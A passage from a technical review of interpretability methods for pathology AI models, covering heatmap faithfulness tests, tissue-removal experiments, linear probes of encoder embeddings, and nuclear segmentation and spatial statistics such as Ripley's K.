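Attention heatmaps compared better with other methods in classification. The clearest exceptions to the general pattern were two settings on CAMELYON16, one with an attention model and one with a Mamba model, where attention heatmaps were not significantly less faithful than integrated gradients. Finding metastases is a comparatively simple task, and these models were nearly perfect at it, so an attention map that works there may be weak evidence that attention maps work for survival prediction. For a transformer that predicted survival in kidney cancer, LRP and the single-patch score highlighted similar areas of an example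 slide, while attention highlighted considerably different ones.

The single-patch score may have a slight advantage in this test because the last steps of patch flipping leave only a few patches, which is similar to how that score is computed. But this advantage can't explain why LRP also beat attention so clearly. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that all these methods score patches one by one, so they can't represent a model that responds only when two kinds of tissue occur together.

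They also compared heatmaps with independent measurements of gene activity. They trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in small regions of four breast cancer slides, then checked whether its heatmaps matched patch-level measurements that the model had never seen. For the gene FASN, the three leading methods reached correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the slides. For ERBB2, correlations ranged from about 0.15 to 0.64. Attention did worse for both genes. With four slides and two genes, this is a proof of concept, but the check is useful because a heatmap that followed only staining differences would be unlikely to match the gene's activity.

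### HIPPO: taking tissue out and putting it in

A heatmap test removes the regions the heatmap ranks highest, but a researcher with a specific hypothesis can instead choose which tissue to test. Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers*, do this with HIPPO, a tool that removes chosen patches from a slide or adds patches from another. They trained attention models to detect metastases on CAMELYON16, using six encoders, and examined the best model for each encoder. The test set had 80 normal slides and 49 with metastases.

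Kaczmarzyk and colleagues began by removing every patch that touched an outlined tumour. A model that relies on tumour should then classify all 49 slides as normal. The model built on UNI had classified the original test slides perfectly, but it still predicted metastasis in 27% of these slides, and in 41% of those that had contained large metastases. When they also removed a margin of about 1 mm around each tumour, the overall figure fell from 27% to 12%. The model therefore appears to use tissue near the tumour as well as the tumour itself.

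To confirm this, they cut rings of tissue from around the tumours and added them to the normal slides. On average, rings about 1 mm wide produced a positive prediction for 10 of the 49 tumours with UNI and 5 with Phikon. Rings that started 256 µm further out, where tumour cells missed by a pathologist's outline are less likely, still produced one for 7 tumours with UNI and 5 with Phikon. A nearby metastasis may change this tissue, but the tissue is still a poor basis for a diagnosis when the slide contains no tumour.

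Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also used HIPPO to insert the same tumour region, 128 µm wide, into each of the 80 normal slides. The UNI model missed it in 41% of them, CTransPath in 35% and Virchow2 in 30%. The other three models found it every time. These percentages come from a single piece of tumour, so they aren't general miss rates. RetCCL, for example, always found this piece, but detected only 40% of cases when the researchers transplanted whole small metastases into normal slides.

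They then searched for the most tumour a model would miss, by repeatedly adding the patch that affected the prediction least. In some cases they could add up to 1.5 mm², about 90 patches, without a positive prediction. This is a worst case, since real tumours don't consist only of the patches that are hardest for a model to detect. But most of these patches looked much like the ones that did trigger a detection.

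Fat caused the opposite error in some models, making them miss metastases. CTransPath missed the metastasis on one slide, where its attention was concentrated on fat, and removing the fat corrected the prediction. Adding the same fat to other slides with metastases made the models miss a few more, ranging from 1 of 46 with Phikon to 5 of 30 with RetCCL. In this case the attention map suggested the right cause, but confirming it required removing the fat.

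In an experiment with a planted shortcut, attention maps failed to show what the model was using. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to every normal slide, to imitate a pen mark, and trained a new model. It classified the test slides perfectly. On slides with metastases, its attention map highlighted the tumour, as a pathologist would hope. But removing the tumour didn't change the predictions, because they depended only on whether a blue square was present. The evidence for metastasis was the absence of a square, which no heatmap of these slides could show directly.

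Patches with high attention can even push against the model's final prediction. In models that predicted survival, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took the slides with the highest predicted risk and removed the 1% of patches with the most attention. In 45% of the melanoma slides and 40% of the breast cancer slides, those patches had been lowering the predicted risk. HIPPO's search found patches that consistently raised the risk, but the comparison is somewhat circular because the search selects patches by their effect on the prediction.

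### Does removal create unnatural slides?

Like blacking out patches, painting over pixels can change the prediction simply because it damages the image. Costa da Silva, for example, replaced the highest-ranked pixels of each patch with the image's average value, which leaves flat specks that don't occur in real microscope images. The choice of filler can also change the result. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the order of the two best heatmap methods depended on what replaced the removed regions.

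Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that MIL models avoid the problem because they accept any number of patches. A researcher can remove a patch instead of painting over it, so the input still contains only real tissue. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues make the same argument for HIPPO.

The argument holds for the individual patches but not for the slide as a whole. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained their models on random samples of 2,048 patches, so the models are used to smaller sets. But a random sample keeps roughly the slide's mix of tissues, and removing patches by rank changes it. Halfway through the test, a slide might consist almost entirely of fat and stroma. A change in tissue mix affected the UNI model in the HIPPO study, which detected every small metastasis on the original slides but missed one when only the tumour patches remained. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the model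 had relied on the surrounding tissue. Another possibility is that it responded oddly to a lymph node slide with no normal tissue, which it would never have seen in training.

Removing patches at random shows how much the loss of tissue matters by itself, but it doesn't control for a change in the mix of tissue types. A closer control would remove the same number of patches of the same tissue type from elsewhere on the slide. Removal also leaves holes, which is a problem for models that use patch positions, and HIPPO doesn't apply to those models. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered slides may be biologically implausible.

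### Heatmaps that pathologists like

A heatmap can look right without reflecting what the model learned, so judging its appearance is no substitute for these tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed this early on. It compared heatmaps from a trained network with those from an untrained copy, and heatmaps from a network trained on correct labels with those from one trained on shuffled labels. Some popular methods produced much the same heatmaps regardless. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among these methods. Their heatmaps looked convincing partly because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without any training.

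Whether a method passes this check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed. The check is still worth running on slide models. Similar patches have similar embeddings and therefore receive similar attention weights, so even an untrained attention layer would probably produce a map that follows the tissue boundaries.

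Pathologists' preferences can be very consistent. In *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared heatmaps from their own method, CytoMap, with Grad-CAM and ordinary attention maps. The heatmaps were for detecting dividing cells and predicting HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. Four senior and four junior pathologists ranked the three kinds of heatmap by biological relevance for 25 cases, without knowing which was which. CytoMap came first in 86% of the senior pathologists' evaluations and 97% of the junior pathologists' evaluations.

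This ranking measures how plausible the maps look. CytoMap is itself an attention map that the software smooths and then clears of weak responses. Those steps make it easier to read, and could explain some of its appeal, but they don't make it a more accurate picture of what the model computes. Pathologists who reviewed incorrect HER2 predictions judged that the map had highlighted the right tissue in 15% of them.

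The method that agrees best with experts can also differ from the one that scores highest on faithfulness. In Costa da Silva's comparison, Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' outlines, with an overlap score of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. SHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution to the model's output, scored 0.46 on overlap but highest on faithfulness. However, the faithfulness test used the flat specks described above.

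*Explaining Visual-Language Foundation Models for Histopathology* (2026) found a wider gap in CONCH, PathGen and MUSK, three models trained on images paired with text. The regions highlighted by a heatmap method called P-IBISA overlapped little with the regions that experts had labelled, but influenced the models' predictions more. The paper concludes that the models use features that don't fully match the tissue regions humans recognise.

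However, a model can look at the right tissue and still have low overlap, because the experts labelled all the tissue of each type and the model may need only part of it. The study measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A heatmap that lay entirely inside a tumour but covered only a quarter of it would score 0.4.

### Which property of the region mattered

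A heatmap that passes the removal test shows where the evidence is, but not what it consists of. A common next step is to ask a pathologist what the important patches have in common. Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, removed patches one at a time from the input to a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return after surgery. They grouped the patches with the strongest effects, and a pathologist described the groups. Many groups that raised the predicted risk showed fused glands or other known signs of aggressive cancer. One group contained little or no cancer and consisted mostly of muscle and connective tissue. The pathologist could describe what was in these patches, but could not tell which part of it the model had responded to.

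Software can supply the description instead. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches with the highest LRP scores on each HPV-positive slide and counted the types of cells in them. The slides fell into four groups and one outlier. In one group, immune cells inside the tumour made up 44% of the cells in these patches, which fits a known sign of HPV infection. In another, tumour cells made up 74%. A third had many immune cells outside the tumour, and all its slides came from the tonsil, where HPV-related cancers are common. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil rather than the infection, but cell counts can't show whether it did.

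Another approach is to score smaller pieces of tissue. Xu, Hou and Chen, in *Explain Any Pathological Concept*, divided colon images into individual cells, glands and larger regions, and estimated a Shapley value for each piece. The Shapley value of piece $i$ is the average change in the prediction when that piece joins a set $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}^{-1}\sum_{S\in S_k(i)}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

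Here $n$ is the number of pieces, $v(S)$ is the prediction with only the pieces in $S$ visible, and $S_k(i)$ contains the sets of a given size that leave out $i$. This method gives credit to pieces that can stand in for each other, unlike removing one piece at a time. An average image had 286 cells, which gave far too many combinations to test, so Xu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the large one and sampled combinations from it.

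The cell-level results are hard to trust. Xu and colleagues report 87% to 98% accuracy for classification based on segmented glands, but only 2% to 8% based on segmented cells. Guessing between two classes should give about 50%. Accuracy that far below chance suggests that hiding everything except the cells pushed the models towards one answer, another case of the unnatural-input problem.

Even a reliable score for every cell would not show whether the cell's size, colour or distance from its neighbours mattered. The HIPPO study has the same limit with lymphocytes. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides to high-risk ones, the average predicted risk fell from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Lymphocytes are the obvious explanation, but staining could also have contributed, because the slides came from TCGA and the added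 patches were often stained at a different hospital. Removing lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides avoids this problem, and it raised the predicted risk, though only from 0.002 to 0.005 in breast cancer and from 0.064 to 0.126 in melanoma. Removal still doesn't show which property mattered, because a lymphocyte-rich patch has more cells, smaller nuclei, tighter spacing and a bluer colour than most of its surroundings, and removing it takes all of these away at once.

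## Testing what can be read out of the model's embeddings

Software can measure nuclear size, spacing and colour individually, although patch removal can't separate them. A researcher can then check which of these properties the embeddings contain and rule out the others, because the classifier can't use information that is missing from the embeddings.

### Fitting a linear probe

The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a measured property from the embeddings. For the mean nuclear area in a patch, the procedure is:

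1. Run the frozen encoder on every patch and store the embeddings.
2. Outline the nuclei with segmentation software and compute their mean area in each patch.
3. Divide the patients into a training group and a test group, keeping all of a patient's patches together.
4. Fit a regularised linear model to the training patches.
5. Predict the area in the test patches and compare the predictions with the measurements.

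Ridge regression, a common choice for step 4, minimises

$$\sum_i \big(y_i-b-\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_2^2$$

where $y_i$ is the measured area in patch $i$, $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the embedding, and the probe learns $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. The penalty, with strength $\lambda$, keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe with 1,024 weights could fit a few hundred patches perfectly, noise included.

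The usual score is R-squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted area and $\bar{y}$ is the average area in the test patches. R² is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. If the areas have a standard deviation of 10 µm² and the probe's typical (root-mean-square) error is 5 µm², R² is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

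The probe learns to predict the software's measurements, including the software's mistakes. If the software draws nuclei too large on dark slides, an embedding that encodes only darkness will predict some of the variation in measured nuclear area.

### Keeping patients apart

Patches from one patient share their tissue and stain, so a probe can score well by identifying the patient. Suppose four patients have mean nuclear areas of 30, 40, 50 and 60 µm², with half of each patient's patches 5 µm² above that patient's mean and half 5 µm² below. Suppose also that the embeddings encode the exact tint of each patient's slide but nothing about nuclei.

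If every patient has patches in both the training and the test set, the probe can learn to predict 30 for one tint, 40 for the next and so on. Its squared error is 25 on every patch, while the variance of the areas is 150, so R² is 1 − 25/150 = 0.83. On new patients, whose tint is unrelated to their nuclei, R² would be zero or lower.

*AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola and Maggio, 2019) found that sharing patients between training and validation inflated the scores of deep learning models by up to 41%, even with carefully repeated cross-validation. According to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Oner and colleagues reanalysed a prominent lung cancer model and found that its apparent performance collapsed once they split the data by patient. Hospital signals can leak in the same way, so *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) splits its data by both patient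 and hospital when it probes encoders.

### Nuclear size, shape, colour and orientation

Le, Shen and colleagues at PathAI made an early attempt to decode nuclear features in *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (2024). They fitted linear probes to the embeddings of a small vision transformer and recovered the size, shape, colour and orientation of nuclei. Their probes used an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sets many weights to exactly zero, so it can show whether a few numbers in the embedding are enough to predict a property.

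The angle of a nucleus in the image depends partly on how a technician placed the tissue on the glass. Turning the slide changes the angle but not the diagnosis, so a good diagnostic classifier should ignore orientation, even though an encoder can preserve it.

Le and colleagues tested the probes on 20% of the patches and did not mention splitting them by patient, so their scores may be inflated. They also applied probes fitted on breast cancer to prostate cancer, which is a harder test because recognising individual breast cancer patients doesn't help with prostate slides. They called the work preliminary, and a later version added a sparse autoencoder.

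### Reading the embedding at each nucleus

The average nuclear area of a patch gives little information about any one cell. *CellPath-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 frozen encoders preserve information about individual cells. It used 25 tissue sections from 11 organs, with about 7 million cells in total. Each section had an H&E image and a Xenium measurement, which records where in the tissue each gene is active. The cell types therefore came from gene activity rather than from someone's judgment of the cells' appearance.

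A vision transformer keeps a vector for each small square of a patch. Zhao and colleagues located each nucleus on this grid and interpolated between the nearest vectors. They trained linear probes to predict the cell's type from the result, and trained others on the average of all the vectors in the patch. Here are some of the macro-F1 scores for nine cell types, from probes trained and tested on separate regions of the same section:

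| Encoder | Patch average | At the nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-1 | 27.0% | 36.7% |
| UNI | 26.4% | 34.7% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L (natural images) | 24.3% | 30.4% |
| OmiCLIP | 25.0% | 29.2% |

All 30 encoders did better at the nucleus than with the patch average. The mean gain, which also includes a simpler task with three cell types, ranged from 4.6 points for OmiCLIP to 10.1 for H-Optimus-1. Some of this gain is guaranteed, because every cell in a patch has the same patch average and a probe that uses it has to give a lymphocyte and the tumour cell next to it the same label. The patch average could still encode how many lymphocytes the patch contains.

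Pooling also hides differences between encoders. H-Optimus-1 leads DINOv3 ViT-L by less than 3 points on patch averages, but by more than 6 at the nucleus. *Domain-specific optimization and diverse evaluation of self-supervised models for histopathology* (2023) reported a similar effect for dividing cells. Adding the vectors from the centre of the patch to its summary vector made them easier to detect, especially at 10×.

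The choice of which vectors to probe matters because most slide-level classifiers receive one vector per patch. Information that a probe finds only at individual nuclei may never reach these classifiers. The vector at a nucleus also contains information that the transformer has mixed in from the rest of the patch, so a probe may identify a cell's type partly from its neighbours.

The scores were lower on new tissue. UNI2 scored 36.4% within a section, 28.9% on new sections from a familiar organ and 23.7% on organs missing from the training data. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these tests directly, because the tests use different training and test sets. Still, a probe's success on one section is weak evidence that it will work on others.

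### Four controls for a probe

A high R² on new patients can still have several explanations. Here are invented scores for a nuclear-area probe and four controls, all on the same test patients:

| What the probe receives | What it predicts | R² | Explanation this row tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings from the pathology encoder | True areas | 0.70 | |
| Embeddings from the pathology encoder | Shuffled areas | −0.02 | Chance, or a fault in the evaluation |
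| Average pixel colour | True areas | 0.45 | Larger nuclei make a patch bluer |
| Embeddings from an untrained encoder | True areas | 0.50 | The information survives a random network |
| Embeddings from a natural-image encoder | True areas | 0.65 | Training on ordinary photographs is enough |

In this example, chance can't explain the score, and the embeddings contain more information about nuclear area than average colour does. But the pathology encoder scores only 0.05 higher than the natural-image encoder.

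Beating shuffled labels is the easiest control to pass. *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (Ndubuisi, 2026) used 11 encoders to predict the activity of four groups of genes in 285 breast cancer patients. All 44 combinations of encoder and gene group clearly beat shuffled labels. But for the basal genes, the proportions of cancer, stroma and dead tissue predicted activity almost as well as the best encoder's embeddings (a correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.49). In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), four encoders beat shuffled labels in all 32 tests, but no encoder was significantly better than another.

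A related control tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words random labels that a probe could learn only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real task and 85% on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the embeddings contain. A pathology version could give each patient a random number and test the probe on new patches from the same patients. A high score would show that the probe can recognise patients.

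The colour control is a probe that receives only the average red, green and blue of each patch. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Image Compression for Gigapixel Histopathology Image Analysis*, compared these three numbers with embeddings, using a small neural network as the classifier. On lymph node patches, colour alone separated tumour from other tissue with 77% accuracy, compared with 79% to 81% for three encoders trained without labels. Across nine tissue types in rectal cancer, colour reached 50%, while the best of the three encoders reached 76.5%. For muscle, colour did better than all three. Current encoders are much stronger, but the comparison still takes little compute. If embeddings beat the colour control, average colour cannot fully explain their accuracy, though they could still encode finer patterns of colour.

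An untrained encoder has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights, and its output can still retain the information in an image. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, used an untrained encoder as a control on brain scans and found that the model didn't need training to encode the scanning site. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes identified the site with a score of 0.948 from a pretrained model, 0.956 from an untrained copy, and 0.95 from the raw scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points.

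Rahbar also looked for cases where pretraining helped predict age, sex or diagnosis. On one random split of the data, a pretrained model was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of 30 comparisons, but this fell to one when the results were averaged over 50 splits. Interpreting a small gap between an encoder and its control therefore requires repeated splits.

An encoder trained on natural images shows how much general visual training can achieve. In *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict where 27 kinds of cells occur. Eight pathology encoders had average scores of 0.44 to 0.54, compared with 0.33 to 0.35 for three natural-image encoders. Size could explain some of this gap, since several of the pathology encoders are very large. But UNI is about the same size as DINOv3 ViT-L and also scored higher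 in CellPath-Bench. The advantage of pathology encoders depends on the property being predicted. In Ndubuisi's study, a natural-image encoder predicted the activity of immune genes slightly better than the pathology model CONCH (0.48 compared with CONCH's 0.47), but was far worse at predicting how fast tumour cells multiply (0.28 compared with 0.47).

### Comparing whole embedding spaces

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the embeddings of two models. Unlike a probe, it does not need a property to predict. The researcher gives both models the same patches, computes the distance between every pair of embeddings within each model, and correlates the two lists of distances. A high correlation means that patches far apart in one model also tend to be far apart in the other. The two models' embeddings can have different lengths because the method compares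 only distances.

Mishra and Lotter (2025), in *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, applied this to six pathology models and a natural-image baseline. They used 50,000 TCGA patches from four cancer types, in five batches, and correlated the ranks of the distances. The most similar pair, UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath, had a correlation of only 0.555. UNI2 shares a training method with both Prov-GigaPath and Virchow2, yet it was the pathology model least similar to Virchow2. The baseline's correlation with every pathology model was below 0.3 except for PLIP (0.503), perhaps because PLIP had learned from far fewer pathology images than the others.

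Mishra and Lotter then tested what the distances depend on, using Cliff's delta:

$$\delta=P(d_{\text{between}}>d_{\text{within}})-P(d_{\text{between}}<d_{\text{within}})$$

Here $d_{\text{within}}$ is the distance between two random patches from the same slide, and $d_{\text{between}}$ is the distance between two from different slides. For the pathology models, $\delta$ ranged from 0.60 to 0.76. A $\delta$ of 0.76 means that two patches from different slides are farther apart than two from the same slide about 88% of the time. When Mishra and Lotter compared distances within and between cancer types instead of slides, $\delta$ was only 0.12 to 0.21.

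Some dependence on the slide is expected, since tumours differ between patients. Staining also contributes, since stain normalisation reduced the slide effect by 5.5% for CONCH and 20.5% for PLIP. Cancer type can still be easy to decode when its effect on distances is weak, because a linear probe can rely on a few numbers that separate the cancers, while a distance is calculated from every number in the embedding.

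The choice of distance also affects how similar the models appear. UNI2's average correlation with the other pathology models was 0.421, almost the lowest, with ordinary (Euclidean) distances, but 0.527 with a distance based on correlation. Other methods, such as those in *Information-driven Fusion of Pathology Foundation Models for Enhanced Disease Characterization* (2025), compare each patch's nearest neighbours, which can differ between two models even when the overall layouts of their embeddings are similar.

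### Encoded but unused, used but not decoded

Neither method shows what a classifier does with the embeddings. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, the mean nuclear area of a patch and its cell density minus that of normal tissue, in thousands of cells per mm². Suppose also that a classifier ignores the area and flags a patch as abnormal if its density differs from normal by more than 1.5.

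| Patch | Nuclear area (µm²) | Relative density | Distance from normal density | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 30 | −1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 70 | +1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 40 | +2 | 2 | Yes |

Like model A in the four-tumour example, this model encodes nuclear area but does not use it. A linear probe recovers nuclear area with an R² of 1, but changing it cannot change the prediction.

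In brain scans, Rahbar found a real example of information that classifiers can do without. Removing the directions that linear probes used to identify the scanning site did not harm classifiers that predicted a single label, although it did harm a model that outlined brain structures. *Same Encoder, Different Winner* (2026) found a related mismatch in fluorescence images of cells. Masking out the background made cell measurements easier to decode, but it did not make the embeddings better at matching samples that had received the same treatment, and sometimes made them worse.

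The table also shows how a linear probe can miss a feature that the classifier uses. The prediction depends only on the distance from normal density, which is large when density is very low or very high. A straight line can't fit this pattern, so the best linear fit predicts 1.5 for every patch and has an R² of 0. A small neural network could recover the distance from the same embeddings. But a more flexible probe can also learn more of the task on its own, and Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy when identifying parts of speech.

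## Measuring cells and how they are arranged

Training a probe for nuclear area or cell density requires measured values, and so does supporting any claim that a model responds to how cells are arranged. To get these values, software outlines every nucleus, assigns it a cell type, records its centre (the centroid) and summarises the list in a few numbers.

### From pixels to a list of cells

Nuclei in tumours often touch or overlap, so software that only separates blue pixels from pink ones would count a clump as one large nucleus. *HoVer-Net* (Graham, Vu and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to predict whether each pixel belongs to a nucleus, how far it lies from the nucleus's centre horizontally and vertically, and which type of cell it belongs to. The distances run from −1 at one edge of the nucleus to 1 at the other. Where two nuclei touch side by side, the horizontal value jumps from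 1 to −1, and the software separates them there. It then combines the type predictions for the pixels in each nucleus to choose its cell type.

StarDist represents each nucleus as a polygon by predicting the distance from the centre to the edge in many directions, as *ConvNeXt-backbone HoVerNet for nuclei segmentation and classification* (2022) summarises. This assumes that a straight line from the centre can reach every part of the edge without leaving the nucleus, which suits round nuclei but can fail for deeply folded ones. *Second-order spatial analysis of shapes of tumor cell nuclei* (Choi, Kurtek and colleagues, 2025) lists folds and indentations among the common abnormalities of tumour nuclei.

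Newer tools build on large pretrained encoders. *CellViT++* (Hörst, Rempe and colleagues, 2025) comb

ines encoders such as UNI and Virchow with a segmentation network trained on PanNuke, a public collection of about 190,000 nuclei from 19 tissue types. PanNuke has only five labels: neoplastic, inflammatory, epithelial, connective and dead. "Inflammatory" includes lymphocytes, neutrophils and macrophages, so these labels can't show whether lymphocytes cluster around the tumour. To assign finer labels, CellViT++ trains a small classifier on the encoder's vector for each nucleus, leaving the segmentation unchanged.

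If a researcher uses UNI to label the cells and then probes UNI's embeddings for those labels, the comparison can be circular because the probe partly recovers UNI's own output. H&E staining also limits how fine the labels can be. Graham and colleagues note that T and B lymphocytes have different roles but look so similar that they are extremely hard to tell apart.

The tools still make many mistakes. *HoVer-NeXt*, a faster pipeline developed for colorectal cancer, reports an F1 score of 0.84 for finding nuclei. A tool would get this score if it missed 16% of the nuclei and 16% of its detections were false. The mean balanced accuracy for assigning types was 0.758. Hörst and colleagues report panoptic quality averaged over cell types. This measure multiplies a detection score by how closely the predicted outlines overlap the true ones. Their best version scored 0.498 on PanNuke, about what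 a detection score of 0.7 and an overlap of 0.7 would give.

Accuracy can be lower on unfamiliar slides. *Towards Comprehensive Cellular Characterisation of H&E slides* (2025) reports that existing methods perform poorly on rare cell types and new kinds of data. Its tool, HistoPLUS, was trained on 108,722 nuclei of 13 types and improved detection quality by 5.2% across four independent groups of patients. Transformer-based tools can also miss more cells than convolutional ones. *CellVTA* (2025) added a module to a transformer to correct this and brought its detection close to that of the best convolutional network.

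### Size, shape and texture of nuclei

Once software has outlined a nucleus, it can measure the area $A$ and perimeter $P$. A common measure of shape is circularity, $4\pi A/P^2$, which is 1 for a circle and 0.84 for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The simplest measure of texture is how much pixel brightness varies inside the outline. *DLBCL-Morph* (2020) applied this approach to lymphoma, using HoVer-Net to outline every tumour nucleus and saving each one as a separate black-and-white image for measurement.

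Area is sensitive to small errors in the outline. If the software outlines a round nucleus 0.5 µm too far out on every side, and the nucleus is 8 µm wide, the measured area rises by 27%, while the centroid stays the same. The slide also shows only a slice of each nucleus, so some of the variation in measured size comes from where the blade cut. A cut 4 µm from the centre of a spherical nucleus 10 µm wide produces a disc only 6 µm wide.

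Choi and colleagues argue that describing a nucleus with a few numbers, such as circularity, loses too much information about its shape. They instead compare whole outlines by measuring how much one would have to bend and stretch to match another, then test whether nearby nuclei resemble each other. They used 50 square windows of tumour and 50 of other tissue, all from five breast cancer images. In tumour tissue, nuclei 6 to 13 µm apart were more alike in size and shape than they would be if the outlines were shuffled among the positions. At larger distances, starting at a median of about 15.5 µm, nuclei were more varied than expected. Other tissue showed no consistent pattern.

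Choi and colleagues suggest that the short-range similarity reflects tight clusters of genetically related cells. Segmentation errors could also contribute, since software that splits one nucleus in two creates close neighbours of similar size. The method is slow, taking about 39 minutes for a tumour window with around 185 nuclei.

### Counts and densities

The simplest measure of how cells are arranged is their density, $\lambda=N/A$, where $N$ is the number of nuclei and $A$ is now the area of the field. For example, 100 nuclei in a field of 500 × 500 µm give a density of 0.0004 per µm², or 400 per mm². Researchers often compute density separately for each cell type.

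Dividing the field into a grid adds some information about location. The Morisita–Horn index uses the grid to measure whether two cell types occur in the same places:

$$\mathrm{MH}=\frac{2\sum_i p_i q_i}{\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i q_i^2}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of tumour cells and lymphocytes, respectively, that lie in square $i$. If the tumour cells are split evenly between squares 1 and 2, and the lymphocytes evenly between squares 1 and 3, the index is 0.5. It would be the same if the three squares were far apart, because the formula ignores which squares are neighbours.

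### Ripley's K and the pair correlation function

Ripley's K function measures whether nuclei cluster at a given distance $r$. It is the average number of other nuclei within $r$ of a nucleus, divided by the density:

$$K(r)=\frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[d_{ij}\le r]$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between nuclei $i$ and $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_{ij}$ corrects for neighbours beyond the edge of the image. If half of the circle centred on nucleus $i$ and passing through nucleus $j$ lies inside the image, the pair counts twice.

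If nuclei lie completely at random, each has an average of $\lambda\pi r^2$ neighbours within $r$, so $K(r)=\pi r^2$. A higher value indicates clustering, and a lower one indicates dispersion. Many researchers use $L(r)=\sqrt{K(r)/\pi}$ instead, because $L(r)-r=0$ at every distance when nuclei are placed at random.

Take the field above, with 100 nuclei in 500 × 500 µm, and a radius of 20 µm. Randomness predicts 0.0004 × π × 20² ≈ 0.50 neighbours per nucleus. Suppose the observed average is 1.2. Then

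$$K(20)=\frac{1.2}{0.0004}=3{,}000\ \text{µm}^2,\qquad L(20)-20=\sqrt{\frac{3{,}000}{\pi}}-20\approx 10.9\ \text{µm}$$

K is above the 1,257 µm² expected if the nuclei were placed at random, so these nuclei cluster. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because random placement would produce about 25 pairs within 20 µm, give or take 5, and this field has 60. A single sparse cell type, such as lymphocytes scattered through a tumour, could give numbers like these. The tumour windows of Choi and colleagues had about 20 times as many nuclei per unit area.

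K can be high even when cells don't attract each other. Suppose the 100 nuclei lie at random, but only in the left half of the field, because the right half is empty glass. The density in the left half is double the average, so each nucleus has about 1.0 neighbours within 20 µm and $L(20)-20$ is 8.3 µm. This looks much like the clustered example, but restricting the calculation to the left half would remove the effect. Nuclear size lowers K at very short distances, even if nothing else keeps the cells apart, because the centres of two round nuclei 8 µm wide can't be closer than 8 µm unless the nuclei overlap.

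K is also cumulative, so clustering at short distances continues to raise it at longer ones. The pair correlation function avoids this by considering only neighbours at distance $r$:

$$g(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi r}\frac{dK(r)}{dr}$$

The function $g$ equals 1 under randomness, and higher values mean more pairs than expected at that distance. In the example, if each nucleus has an average of 0.63 neighbours between 20 and 30 µm away, as randomness predicts, the area-weighted average of $g$ over this ring is 1. But K at 30 µm is 4,571, compared with 2,827 under randomness, because it still includes the crowding within 20 µm.

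Both functions have cross-type versions, which count cells of type $q$ around cells of type $p$:

$$K_{pq}(r)=\frac{1}{\lambda_q N_p}\sum_{i\in p}\sum_{j\in q} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[d_{ij}\le r],\qquad g_{pq}(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi r}\frac{dK_{pq}(r)}{dr}$$

Suppose the field contains 80 tumour cells and 20 lymphocytes, with 24 tumour–lymphocyte pairs within 20 µm. On average, each tumour cell then has 0.3 lymphocytes within that distance, and each lymphocyte has 1.2 tumour cells. Dividing either average by the density of the neighbouring type gives a cross-type K of 3,750 µm², about three times the value expected if the cells were placed at random. A researcher can check that this reflects mixing of the two types, and not just clustering of all the cells, by keeping the positions fixed and shuffling the cell-type labels.

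### Cell graphs

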